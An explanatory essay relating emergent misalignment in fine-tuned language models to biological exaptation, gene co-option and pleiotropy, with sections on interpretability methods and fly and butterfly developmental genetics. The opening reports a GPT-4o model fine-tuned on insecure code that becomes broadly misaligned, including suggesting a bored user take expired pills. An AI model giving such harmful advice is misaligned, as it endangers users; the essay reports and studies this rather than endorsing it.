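# Repurposed internal mechanisms in neural networks and the spread of alignment-relevant behaviour to unrelated tasks

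## Training, circuits and the question of side effects

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a small set of examples, usually to improve it at one task. It sometimes also changes the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks, which developers do not expect. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer containing an undisclosed security hole. One request asks for a function that copies a file, and the code in the answer copies the file and then gives every user of the machine permission to alter it. As expected, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But when a user said they felt bored, it also suggested looking through the medicine cabinet for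 expired pills, saying that the right amount might make them woozy. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to human interests, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o.

The 6,000 answers consist of code and contain no medical advice. The model may already have been able to produce bad medical advice before it was fine-tuned on insecure code. Fine-tuning may have reused mechanisms from its earlier training on an enormous amount of text instead of building new ones. Betley and colleagues propose a version of this hypothesis in which the same internal features drive many kinds of harmful behaviour, so training that promotes a feature because it helps produce insecure code also promotes the other harms. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, November 2026) still described the cause as contested.

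If training puts existing mechanisms to new use, its side effects might be predictable. A developer could identify which mechanism a set of training examples draws on, find out what else that mechanism does, and expect changes there. Two questions are open: whether training does reuse mechanisms in this way, and whether knowing this would let developers predict where side effects will occur. The answer to the first could be yes and the second still no. Both questions matter in practice because developers also use training to make models safer, and removing one bad behaviour could alter others.

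### Inside a language model

One sentence illustrates most of the terms. Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, continues with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how the model produces this answer.

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces new tokens one at a time, using two sets of numbers called parameters and activations. Training sets the parameters, or weights, which then stay the same whatever the user types. The model computes the activations from the parameters and the text it is processing, so replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in that text changes the activations. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, while most experiments that look for mechanisms change the activations.

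The activations that matter most here are in the residual stream, a vector (list of numbers) that the model keeps for each token. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but passes information between layers. Because layers add to the vector rather than overwrite it, anything an early layer contributes about Texas remains available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it.

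Each token has its own stream, and attention heads copy information from one stream to another. The model needs this to predict "Austin", because it makes the prediction from the vector at the last word, "is", which starts out with no information about Dallas. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. The attention layers alternate with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which consist of simple units called neurons and process the information at each token separately.

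A typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore look for directions instead of single neurons. A vector with thousands of entries is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction is a line through that space. The working assumption is that a model represents a property such as "this concerns Texas" along some direction, and that the further an activation lies along it, the more strongly the property is present. A property represented in this way is called a feature. Some properties seem to need several directions, which together span a subspace.

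Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to find features without deciding beforehand what to look for. This second, much simpler network learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Someone then labels each direction after reading the passages of text on which it is most active. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used dictionaries of about 65,000 directions for each layer of a small Google model. Dictionaries for larger models have had millions of entries, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) mentions that researchers found features related to deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet. The labels deserve some suspicion. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a sparse autoencoder's output as a proposal, because a feature can have a coherent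 set of example texts and still play no part in the behaviour under study.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes naming some capital. Both groups activate features that promote the word "Austin". So the model takes the same two steps a person would, although a shortcut from the question to the answer also operates. This is one of the clean cases, and the method gave its developers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

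### How training changes the model

Pretraining comes first and uses nearly all of the training data. The model predicts each next token in a large body of text, and after every batch an algorithm slightly adjusts all the parameters in the direction that would have made the actual next tokens more probable. Claude 3.5 Haiku presumably learned the connections among Dallas, Texas and Austin at this stage.

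Supervised fine-tuning applies the same kind of adjustment to a much smaller set of prompts with example answers. A developer who wanted a model to name the wrong capital would write thousands of questions about capitals, attach a wrong city to each, and train on the pairs. Maarten Buyl, a computer scientist at Ghent University, puts the difference in scale at "many orders of magnitude" in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) explains that fine-tuning needs so little data because the model has already learned rich linguistic patterns. In that loose sense, all fine-tuning reuses what the model learned in pretraining. The claim that a particular mechanism produces a particular side effect is harder to establish and needs evidence.

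Many of the experiments on side effects use low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights unchanged and learn a small correction to them. Suppose a layer's weights form a 4,096 by 4,096 table, or about 16.8 million numbers. The adapter builds its correction by multiplying two thin tables, one 4,096 by r and the other r by 4,096, where r is the rank. At rank 32, which Domingues and colleagues used, the thin tables hold about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% of the original. For any input, a rank-r correction can change the layer's output along at most r directions, and at rank 1 along only one. Later layers may transform that change in complicated ways, but it enters the network along few enough directions to study.

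In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers itself instead of training on example answers. A person or a program scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. For the Dallas question, the program might give one point for "Austin" and none for anything else. Because the model writes the answers, the method mainly strengthens behaviour the model already shows at least occasionally.

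Open-ended answers, such as advice to a bored user, are harder to score than a factual answer like "Austin". An experiment may produce tens of thousands of them, so researchers use an LLM judge, a second language model that scores each answer according to written instructions. Betley and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the harm in each answer from 0 to 100, and used a similar judge to filter out incoherent answers so that they would not mistake a broken model for a malicious one. In the benchmark of Domingues and colleagues, where 100 means fully aligned, an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. These cut-offs are conventions, and Domingues and colleagues cite earlier work in which the misalignment rate shifted substantially when researchers scored identical answers with a different judge or threshold. They average the results of two judges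 from different model families. It is therefore safest to compare a misalignment rate such as 20% with rates from the same judge and the same questions.

### What steering and ablation can show

A direction that is active whenever a model gives harmful advice may not be the cause of that advice. Models carry plenty of information that they do not use for the output at hand, and a direction may also simply accompany the real cause. *Knocked Off Course* (2026) gives an example from models that control robots. The researchers imposed a rotation that the model had not commanded, and they could read this rotation from a direction in the model's activations at the point where it settled on a corrective turn. If the turn depended on that direction, adding more of it should have made the turn larger and erasing it should have made the turn smaller. Neither edit changed the turn much, which suggests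 that the model made almost no use of the direction even though it correlated with the rotation.

So researchers intervene. In steering, they add a direction v to the residual stream while the model runs, so the activation h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. If the behaviour now appears where it otherwise would not, the direction is sufficient for it, at least in that context. In ablation, they remove a direction or a whole component. To remove a direction v of length 1, they replace h with h − (h·v)v, which removes only the part of the activation along v. To remove a component such as an attention head, they can set its output to zero. If the behaviour disappears, what they removed was necessary for it. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, require both results before they regard a direction as reliably controlling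 a behaviour.

The Dallas circuit passed tests of both kinds. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something that was not a capital. They suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, which is harsher than removing them. Then they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This swap is the most convincing of the three tests because randomly damaging a network is unlikely to produce that particular word.

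Few results are this clear, and each test can mislead. Removing enough of any network makes it worse at everything, so a drop in performance after ablation proves little without a comparison. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) also remove a random set of components of the same number and type, and count only the damage beyond that caused by the random removal as evidence of necessity. They point out that even then, a component may be critical for one task only because it is critical for every task. Ablation can also leave a behaviour intact because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* observes, several circuits may implement the same behaviour, in which case removing one reveals little about its role.

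Steering has a different weakness. It shows what a direction can do, which may differ from what the direction does in normal use. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a strong push can put the activations into a state that ordinary text never produces, and that it skips the earlier steps that would normally activate the feature. Adding "Texas" might well yield "Austin" even in a model that normally answers by the shortcut alone.

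Components can also be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient to produce it. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) studied how models that take both images and text work out the direction in which one object lies from another. Removing a small set of attention heads eliminated at least 90% of the effect, but keeping only a set of heads restored none of the behaviour until the set included nearly all the heads in the model.

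A convincing case that the model trained on insecure code reuses an existing mechanism would start with a direction that exists before fine-tuning. Adding this direction to the original model should produce the harmful advice, removing it from the fine-tuned model should stop the advice, and fine-tuning should have made it more active. These results would not show whether the direction has a new effect or only more of its old one, so researchers would also need to run the same steering test before and after fine-tuning.

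Biology is relevant because evolution also builds new functions from existing parts. A trait that now serves a use it did not originally evolve for is called an exaptation. Biologists have also studied the side effects of this reuse by experiment. In *Interlocking of co-opted developmental gene networks in Drosophila*, Molina-Gil, Sotillos and colleagues (2023) deleted a genetic switch that is active in both the developing breathing organ and the testis of the fruit fly. The breathing organ formed normally, but the males were sterile.

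## Exaptation and gene co-option: definitions and evidence

Young mammals have open seams, called sutures, between the bony plates of their skulls. Sutures help them pass through the birth canal, but Charles Darwin pointed out in 1859 that young birds and reptiles also have them, even though they hatch from eggs. He inferred that sutures arise from the way skulls grow and that mammals later took advantage of them during birth.

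### Adaptations, exaptations and spandrels

Are sutures an adaptation? In *Exaptation*, the palaeontologists Gould and Vrba (1982) found that biologists gave conflicting answers because they used the word in two senses. For some, an adaptation was any feature that now helps an organism survive and reproduce, which would include sutures. Others reserved the word for features that natural selection built for their current role, which would exclude them. Gould and Vrba adopted the narrower sense and supplied the missing names:

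- An adaptation is a feature that promotes fitness (survival and reproduction) and that natural selection built for its current role.
- An exaptation is a feature that promotes fitness in its current role but evolved for another use, or for no use at all.
- An aptation is any feature that promotes fitness now, whatever its history. The term covers both adaptations and exaptations.

Sutures are therefore an exaptation for birth. A biologist who knows that a feature is useful, but not how it arose, can call it an aptation.

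Some exaptations began as adaptations for something else, and others began as by-products with no use. Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin had already named the by-products "spandrels" in 1979, after the tapering triangular spaces beneath the domes of the basilica of San Marco in Venice. These spaces are a by-product of resting a dome on four arches, and artists later covered them with mosaics. The review *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution* (2012) explains that in living things, selection on one trait can change others that are merely correlated with it, because of physical or developmental constraints.

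Gould and Vrba's own example is the spotted hyena. Females have external genitals that look almost exactly like a male's, and the animals inspect each other's genitals when they meet. Hans Kruuk, the leading expert on the species, concluded that the female organs must have evolved for this greeting. Gould and Vrba suggested instead that selection favoured large, dominant females with high levels of androgens (male sex hormones), that these hormones also produced the genitals, and that the greeting came later. Measurements from 1979 fit this account. Androgen levels were similar in male and female spotted hyenas, but much lower in females than in males in two related species whose females lack these organs. The measurements do not establish the order of events, though, because selection for the greeting could have raised the hormone levels, with size and dominance as the by-product. Gould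 and Vrba conceded that they could not exclude this.

Biologists already used the word "pre-adaptation" for a feature that turned out to suit a later use. They needed it to answer St George Mivart, a critic of Darwin, who argued in 1871 that the early stages of a useful structure would have been useless. The usual answer is that the early stages did something else. For example, 5% of a wing might have kept the animal warm. Gould and Vrba accepted this answer but objected to the word because it suggests that evolution prepared the feature for a use that did not yet exist. The word also makes no sense under the narrower definition of adaptation, since a feature cannot be an adaptation to a role it does not have, and it leaves out by-products, which were never adaptations to anything. They proposed "preaptation" for a feature that could become an exaptation but has not yet done so. The older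 term is still used, and "pre-adaptive" appears in the title of a 2023 paper by Molina-Gil and colleagues.

### Feathers, bones and an objection

Feathers are the standard example of exaptation, but they are harder to classify than sutures because selection kept changing them after birds began to fly. Gould and Vrba describe a scenario that was common at the time, without endorsing it. In it, feathers first kept small running dinosaurs warm. Larger feathers on the arms then helped them catch insects and later made flight possible. Much later, the black heron of Africa began to spread its wings over shallow water as a canopy, whose shade lets it see fish.

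They classify each part separately, and always with respect to a particular use. The basic design of the feather is an adaptation for warmth and an exaptation for flight. The large arm feathers are an adaptation for catching insects and an exaptation for flight. Any changes that selection made to improve flight are "secondary adaptations". Whether a feather is an exaptation therefore depends on the part and the use in question.

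Gould and Vrba wrote that finding a feathered running dinosaur ancestral to birds would show that early feathers were exaptations for flight. Quanta Magazine's *Evolution as Opportunist* reports that fossils have since been found of bird ancestors that had feathers but could not fly. These fossils show that feathers came before flight, but not what the first feathers were for.

A trait can also gain a new use while keeping its old one. The heron, for example, uses its wings both to fly and to fish. Bone may be another example. Gould and Vrba discuss a hypothesis that the earliest vertebrates stored phosphate, which active muscles need, in their skin as calcium phosphate, and that an internal skeleton of bone came considerably later. Bone now both supports the body and stores phosphate, and it holds about 90% of the phosphorus in a human body. Gould and Vrba count such cases as exaptations.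 They are the most important kind for the question of side effects, because a change that improves the part for one use may affect the other.

Critics object that this makes nearly everything an exaptation, because every trait is a modified version of an earlier one. The evolutionary biologist Greger Larson told Quanta Magazine that "nothing was ever designed for what it is currently used for." *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (2015), a post on the biology blog Why Evolution Is True, uses penguins as an example. Penguins swim with modified wings, and the earliest known fossil penguins were already flightless swimmers, though less specialised than later ones. According to the post, ordinary adaptation describes this well enough, and the new word "confuses more than it clarifies". The palaeontologist Mark Norell, who studied with Vrba, worries instead that nobody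 can test a claim about what selection favoured in the distant past.

Joe Thornton, who studies the evolution of molecules, grants that virtually everything is a modification of something earlier, but he thinks the important question is what natural selection acted on. If a mutation lets an enzyme break down a pesticide in the environment, and selection therefore spreads the mutation, the new ability is an adaptation. A hormone that regulated one process and comes to regulate another is an exaptation, because selection did not originally shape it for the second process.

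The objection succeeds against labels for whole organs, since a penguin's flipper is a mixture of old and new, as Gould and Vrba said of any complex feature. The objection is weaker against a narrower claim, such as that a particular stretch of DNA already worked in one organ before another organ existed. Biologists can test that claim, which also partly answers Norell's worry. According to the blog post, Gould and Vrba's proposal for the term was a failure, but according to the 2012 review, their concepts have entered ordinary textbooks.

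### How a gene acquires a new use

Nearly all the cells in an animal contain the same genes. Cells differ because they have different genes active. Each gene has one or more regulatory switches, called enhancers. An enhancer is a stretch of DNA, often near the gene, that controls where and when the gene is active. Proteins called transcription factors operate the switch by attaching to short sequences within it, called binding sites. Transcription factors are themselves encoded by genes, so genes form networks in which a few regulators near the top control many genes below.

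Gene co-option is the recruitment of an existing gene or gene network to a new organ or function. *Conservation and co-option in developmental programmes* (Sanetra, Begemann and colleagues, 2005) describes two ways this can happen. One is that a gene gains new regulatory DNA. The fruit fly *Drosophila biarmipes* has dark spots on its wing tips because the regulatory DNA of a pigmentation gene, *yellow*, acquired binding sites for transcription factors already present in the wing. When researchers put this DNA into the laboratory fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, which has no such spots, it became active in the same part of the wing.

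The other way is for a regulator near the top of a network to become active in a new place. There it can activate its usual targets through the switches they already have. One change may then activate a whole network in a new organ, including genes the organ does not need.

The crystallins, transparent proteins that bend light and make up much of the eye's lens, are the textbook example of single-gene co-option. They did not start out in the eye. According to Molina-Gil and colleagues, the α-crystallin of all vertebrates evolved from a small heat shock protein, a type of protein that protects other proteins under stress. The δ-crystallin of birds evolved from an enzyme that helps make arginine, a building block of proteins, and that function alone would have given little reason to expect it in the eye. A protein can also keep its old function after gaining a new one, as with one α-crystallin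 that still protects proteins in the heart.

Sometimes a gene duplicates before it is co-opted. Sanetra and colleagues point out that many genes have several roles, so a change to the protein itself could do harm. With two copies, one can keep the old role while the other changes. For example, α-lactalbumin, a protein that helps mammals make milk sugar, probably arose from a duplicate of the gene for lysozyme, an enzyme that kills bacteria.

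### A breathing-organ network in the genitals

The best-studied case of a whole gene network being co-opted involves two structures in flies. The posterior spiracle is the breathing organ at the rear of the larva. The posterior lobe is a small hook on the genitals that males of *D. melanogaster* and its closest relatives use to grasp the female during mating. The two structures look nothing alike and develop days apart.

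Glassford (2016), in *Investigating the Evolutionary Origins and Modification of Novel Morphologies*, studied *Pox neuro*, a gene the lobe needs to form properly. He attached the DNA segment that switches this gene on in the lobe to a gene for a fluorescent protein, so that tissue glows wherever the switch is active. The developing lobe glowed, as expected. It also glowed when he put the corresponding segments from species that have no lobe into *D. melanogaster*. In flies that lacked a working *Pox neuro* gene, the segment from one lobeless species, *D. pseudoobscura*, partly restored the lobe, about as well as the *D. melanogaster* segment did. So the switch existed before the lobe and must have had another function.

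The segment was also active in the embryo's posterior spiracle. Glassford cut it into smaller pieces but could not separate the spiracle activity from the lobe activity. He then found many other members of the spiracle network in the lobe, including the signalling pathway that helps control the network. Interfering with that pathway made the lobe much smaller. One gene that starts the signal is strongly active in the developing lobe but only faintly active in the corresponding tissue of lobeless species. This is roughly what one would expect if a change near the top of the network activated the rest of it in the lobe.

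According to Molina-Gil and colleagues, the lobe needs ten genes of the spiracle network, and the same switches drive at least seven of them in both organs. Even the binding sites are the same in the two switches that researchers have examined most closely. They argue that this kind of sharing leaves organs interlocked, so that a change made for one can also appear in another.

Shodja, Glassford and colleagues (2025), in *A Notch signal required for a morphological novelty in Drosophila*, showed that the lobe depends on Notch, a signal that passes between neighbouring cells, as well as on the spiracle network. Weakening the signal made the lobe smaller and misshapen, while strengthening its effect made the lobe larger. The signal is present in the larva's genital tissue more than three days before the lobe begins to form, and it is also present in species without a lobe. Its older role there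 is probably to help the tissue turn inside out as the genitals develop. The lobe therefore seems to combine a network from a distant organ with a signal already used in the genital tissue.

### What counts as proof of co-option

The same genes can be active in two organs without co-option. Animals build their bodies with a limited set of regulatory genes, so similar combinations may evolve independently in two organs, one gene at a time. A convincing case for co-option has to rule out this kind of convergence. Glassford notes that most earlier claims relied on correlations in gene activity, which cannot rule it out.

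Co-option is also better supported if the genes affect one another in the same way in both organs, if the organ that supposedly supplied the network is older, and if the two organs share switches. Oliver, Tong and colleagues (2012), in *A Single Origin for Nymphalid Butterfly Eyespots*, explain why shared switches are so informative. If a network moved as a unit, its switches should work in both places, whereas a network that evolved from scratch would not be expected to use the old ones. All three kinds of evidence support co-option in the posterior lobe. Flies without the lobe have spiracles, so the spiracles are clearly older, even though sources disagree about the lobe's age.

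The case for co-option in butterfly eyespots is weaker and still needs work. In *Shared regulatory networks link vein positioning and eyespot ring formation in butterflies* (2025), Tirtha Das Banerjee and Antónia Monteiro asked whether the coloured rings of an eyespot reuse the network that positions the veins of an insect wing. In a fly's wing, a stripe of cells releases a signalling protein called Dpp, whose concentration falls with distance. The gene *spalt* is active where the concentration is high, and *Optix* is active further out, where it is lower. *Spalt* represses *Optix*, so their regions of activity meet at a sharp boundary, where a vein forms.

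The eyespots of the butterfly *Bicyclus anynana* have a similar layout. Banerjee and Monteiro cut out tiny pieces of developing wing with a laser, measured which genes were active in them, and mapped where those genes were active in intact wings. The gene for Dpp is active at the centre of the eyespot, *spalt* in the black disc around it, and *Optix* in the outer orange ring. When they disabled *spalt*, *Optix* became active in the black disc and orange scales grew there. When they disabled *Optix*, the orange scales turned brown, but *spalt* stayed active in the same place. Earlier experiments on fly wings had found the same asymmetry, where reducing *spalt* lets *Optix* spread but reducing *Optix* does not affect *spalt*.

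This establishes shared genes and at least one shared interaction. It is also reasonably certain that wing veins evolved before eyespots. Oliver and colleagues compared 399 species from the butterfly family Nymphalidae, which includes *Bicyclus*, and found that eyespots most probably arose only once in the family, about 90 million years ago. Wing veins, which both flies and butterflies have, are much older.

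Convergence is harder to exclude. Banerjee and Monteiro did not show that the ring genes respond to Dpp in the eyespot, and their attempts to disable the Dpp gene itself mostly failed. They also did not show that the same switches work in veins and rings. The comparison also relies heavily on flies. In *Bicyclus*, veins develop normally without *Optix*, and two genes that help position fly veins are not active in the young wing. Either flies acquired these features separately or butterflies lost them. Banerjee and Monteiro therefore only "propose" that the vein network was the source. The evidence is better for the centre of the eyespot, whose cells share hundreds of active genes and at least two switches with growing appendages such as legs and antennae.

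Oliver and colleagues found that at least three genes became active in eyespot centres at about the time eyespots appeared. Many species later lost the activity of one or more of these genes there but kept their eyespots. The co-opted network probably included genes that eyespots never needed, and evolution later removed some of them from the network.

### How often a system has other uses in reserve

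Biologists noticed the cases of feathers, crystallins and eyespots because the new uses succeeded, so these cases cannot show how often a system that evolved for one use could also serve others. In 2013 Aditya Barve and Andreas Wagner tried to measure this by simulating metabolisms, the networks of chemical reactions that turn food into the molecules an organism needs.

According to Quanta Magazine, Barve and Wagner began with a model of the 1,397 reactions in the bacterium *E. coli*. They replaced one reaction with another, drawn at random from all known metabolic reactions, and required that the network could still live on glucose. After 5,000 such swaps, the network had little in common with *E. coli* except the ability to live on glucose. They made 500 of these networks and tested each on 49 other foods that they had not selected for. They found that 96% of the networks could live on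 other foods as well, and the average network could use almost five. When Barve and Wagner selected for each of the other foods instead of glucose, most networks could again live on foods they had not been selected for.

Barve and Wagner found that networks with more reactions had more abilities that had not been selected for. The number of reactions mattered more than how easily a cell can convert glucose into another food. Ease of conversion might seem to explain why a network built for glucose can use other foods, but it did not reliably predict which ones.

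Five hundred networks are a tiny sample of the possible ones, so Hosseini and Wagner (2016), in *The potential for non-adaptive origins of evolutionary innovations in central carbon metabolism*, studied 51 reactions at the core of *E. coli*'s metabolism, a system small enough to examine completely. Each reaction can be present or absent, which gives 2⁵¹ (about 2.25 × 10¹⁵) possible metabolisms. For each of ten foods, they counted a metabolism as viable if it could make 13 essential molecules from that food.

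To decide this, they used flux balance analysis, which searches for a set of reaction rates v that maximises the production of the essential molecules, subject to Sv = 0 and to upper and lower limits on each rate. The table S lists how much of each substance each reaction consumes or produces, so Sv = 0 means that no substance inside the cell builds up or runs out. At a hundredth of a second per calculation, checking every metabolism on a single food would have taken one processor about 700,000 years. Hosseini, Barve and Wagner (2015) had already found ways to shorten the task in *Exhaustive Analysis of a Genotype Space Comprising 10^15 Central Carbon Metabolisms*. They could skip most of the cases because a metabolism that cannot live on a food still cannot do so after losing reactions.

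For nine of the ten foods, most metabolisms that could live on that food could also live on at least one of the others. For α-ketoglutarate, 38% could. The average number of extra foods ranged from 0.88 for metabolisms viable on α-ketoglutarate to 5.27 for those viable on acetate. Spare reactions explain only part of this. Hosseini and Wagner also looked at minimal metabolisms, which need every one of their reactions to live on their food. Of the 161 minimal metabolisms for glucose, 154 could use another food, though nearly all of these could use only one. Of the 76 minimal metabolisms for acetate, 16 could use another food, but with five more reactions, over 60% could.

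In this smaller system, chemical similarity mattered a great deal. Among metabolisms viable on glucose, 97.5% could also live on fructose, a closely related sugar, but only 11.7% could live on malate and fewer than 10% on any of the other seven foods. The relation can also be asymmetric. A third of the metabolisms viable on acetate could use glucose, but only 0.23% of those viable on glucose could use acetate. The percentages differ because roughly a hundred times as many metabolisms can live on glucose as on acetate, so those that can use both make up a much smaller share of the glucose group.

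These are measurements of potential, because the ability to live on fructose becomes an exaptation only if an organism encounters fructose and benefits. Hosseini and Wagner say they cannot tell from their method how often this has happened. The models also leave out regulation, so a real cell might have all the necessary genes and fail to switch them on. The two studies differ in how predictable this potential is. A biologist could have learned a good deal about which other foods a metabolism could use from a map of the shared pathways in the system of 51 reactions, but the closeness of two foods was a poor guide in the networks of more than a thousand reactions.

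## How a change to a shared part affects other traits

Co-option leaves several organs dependent on the same gene, so a later mutation in that gene can affect all of them. Biologists use the term pleiotropy for the influence of one gene on several traits. Zhang (2023), in *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy*, gives the example of αB-crystallin, the lens protein that also works in the heart. Mutations that cut the protein short can cause cataracts and an enlarged, weak heart.

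These two effects arise separately, which geneticists call horizontal pleiotropy. In vertical pleiotropy, one effect causes the next. The sickle cell mutation makes haemoglobin clump together when oxygen is low, the clumps deform red blood cells, and the deformed cells block small vessels and reduce blood flow to tissues. The difference matters for preventing side effects. If a mutation shortens life only by raising blood pressure, treating the blood pressure also protects against early death, but the treatment does not help if the mutation shortens life by a separate route.

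### How many traits a gene affects

In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher pictured an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait, and a mutation as a move of that point. A random move is extremely unlikely to run exactly along one axis, so every mutation should change every trait at least slightly. This idea is called universal pleiotropy. The alternative is modular pleiotropy, in which each gene affects a limited group of related traits.

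Measurements support the modular view. Zhang reviews surveys of several species, and in every survey most genes affect few traits while a few genes affect many. In some, researchers disabled genes one at a time. In others, they looked for stretches of DNA (loci) whose natural variants are associated with differences in a trait.

| Organism and unit | Traits examined | Median number affected | Share |
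|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, loci | 70 skeletal traits | 6 | 8.6% |
| Stickleback fish, loci | 54 body-shape traits | 1 | 1.9% |
| Human, genes | 558 traits and diseases | 5 | 0.9% |
| Yeast, deleted genes | 279 cell-shape traits | 7 | 2.5% |
| Yeast, deleted genes | growth in 22 environments | 2 | 9.1% |
| Nematode worm, silenced genes | 44 traits of the early embryo | 4 | 9.1% |
| Mouse, deleted genes | 308 traits | 6 | 1.9% |

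The human figure leaves out genes with no detected effect. In the same survey, the two most pleiotropic genes each affected 123 traits. In the yeast, worm and mouse data on disabled genes, the links between genes and traits also cluster far more than they would by chance.

These medians may be too low, because a survey misses any effect smaller than its measurement error. Zhang calculates that in a large population, natural selection can act on a change of 0.001% in a moderately important trait, which almost no instrument could detect. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* objects that the yeast and mouse surveys used strict statistical thresholds, which avoid false positives but hide many real effects. It cites experiments on fruit flies in which 41% of the mutations tested changed resistance to starvation, 37% changed the response to being startled and 35% changed aggression. However,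 Zhang does not consider universal pleiotropy a scientific hypothesis, because a defender can always attribute a missing effect to a weak test.

The numbers also depend on what counts as a separate trait. Barbitoff, Bogaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Determinants and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex and Mendelian Traits*, compared four databases. In a catalogue of inherited human disorders, the median gene had 11 entries, and fewer than 6% of genes affected only one broad category of trait. In two large population studies, where they grouped correlated traits, the median gene affected one or two groups. They also cite two estimates of how much of the human genome is pleiotropic, both from the UK Biobank, a health study of the British population. One is more than half and the other is 5.4%, and they differ mainly in how the researchers decided which traits were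 independent. A count of the behaviours that fine-tuning changes will likewise depend on which behaviours the researchers test and how small a change they can detect.

Tsepilov, Suveges and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications*, counted the diseases associated with each gene and checked whether variants affected different diseases in the same direction. They analysed 100,526 studies that search the whole genome for variants associated with a trait. Of the 8,285 genes associated with any disease, 64% were associated with at least two, and the average was 4.45. When a variant affected several diseases, it changed the risk of all of them in the same direction in 92.5% of cases. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because many diseases are related. One exception is the variant APOE ε4, which raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease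 but lowers the risk of age-related macular degeneration, a cause of blindness. Variants that affected the most diseases were more likely to raise the risk of some and lower the risk of others.

Groups of cooperating genes show a similar uneven pattern. *Network expansion of genetic associations defines a pleiotropy map* found 886 groups associated with a single human trait and only 73 associated with two or more. The six most pleiotropic groups were each associated with 56 to 110 traits. They included genes for basic tasks such as processing RNA and marking proteins for disposal.

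Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Pleiotropic Effects of Gene Knockouts Are Evolutionarily Transient in Yeasts*, tested whether a gene's side effects in one organism predict its side effects in a close relative. They deleted the same 100 transcription factors, one at a time, in two yeast strains whose genomes differ by about 0.5%, and measured the activity of the other genes. In the first strain, the median deletion changed the activity of 37 genes, and typically only 15% of those also changed in the second strain. The shared effects tended to involve genes closely related to the transcription factor's own function. Of these effects, 10.8% were on genes that the factor is known to control directly, compared with 1% of the unshared effects, about the rate expected by chance. So knowing a gene's function helped predict a minority of its side effects, and most of the others depended on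 small differences in the rest of the genome.

### How evolution separates traits that share a gene

A gene with two jobs may be unable to improve at one without getting worse at the other. Gene duplication removes this conflict. Zhang describes an enzyme in mammals that breaks down two forms of RNA. Breaking down single-stranded RNA helps digest food, while breaking down double-stranded RNA probably helps fight viruses. In an ancestor of a leaf-eating monkey, the gene for this enzyme duplicated. One copy kept its activity against double-stranded RNA. The other acquired nine changes and became better at digesting single-stranded RNA in the monkey's acidic small intestine. Each change weakened the enzyme's activity against double-stranded RNA, so selection would have opposed it if the monkey had had only one copy of the gene.

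The other main solution is a separate switch for each organ. Changing one switch may affect only a single tissue, whereas changing a protein affects every tissue that makes it. The wing spots of *Drosophila biarmipes* arose through changes to a switch. Switches can also separate the effects of a gene in different environments. Zhang cites a yeast study in which one gene helped a laboratory strain grow in one medium but slowed its growth in another. In natural strains that live in similar conditions, the gene is less active in the medium where it does harm. More than 80% of the genes tested in the study showed signs of this kind of regulation.

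These solutions have not eliminated pleiotropy. In *Pleiotropy increases with gene age in six model multicellular eukaryotes*, Martin and Tate (2024) found that pleiotropy increased with the age of the gene in all six species they studied, including humans, mice and fruit flies. They had expected it to be lowest in young genes and to peak in middle-aged ones, but had left open whether the oldest genes would stay near that peak or lose some of their roles through duplication. Genes apparently gain new uses faster than duplication can separate the old ones.

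### An interlocked switch in the fruit fly

If two organs use the same genetic switch, a change to that switch can affect both. The fly larva's breathing organ (the posterior spiracle) and the male's posterior lobe share a switch in this way. Molina-Gil and colleagues found that part of the spiracle network also works in the testis, and that a change useful in the testis had probably altered the spiracle too.

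They began with an unusual pattern in the spiracle of Engrailed, a transcription factor that helps divide an insect's body into segments. For more than 500 million years, arthropods have made Engrailed in the rear part of each segment. In *Drosophila melanogaster*, cells in the front part of one segment also make it, and they form a ring with the usual cells around the spiracle's opening. The ring suggested that Engrailed might help build this round organ, and a comparison of species supported the idea. *Drosophila virilis*, whose lineage separated from that of *D. melanogaster* about 40 million years ago, has the ring and a similar protruding spiracle. A hoverfly whose lineage separated about 100 million years ago has only the usual stripe of Engrailed, and its spiracle protrudes less.

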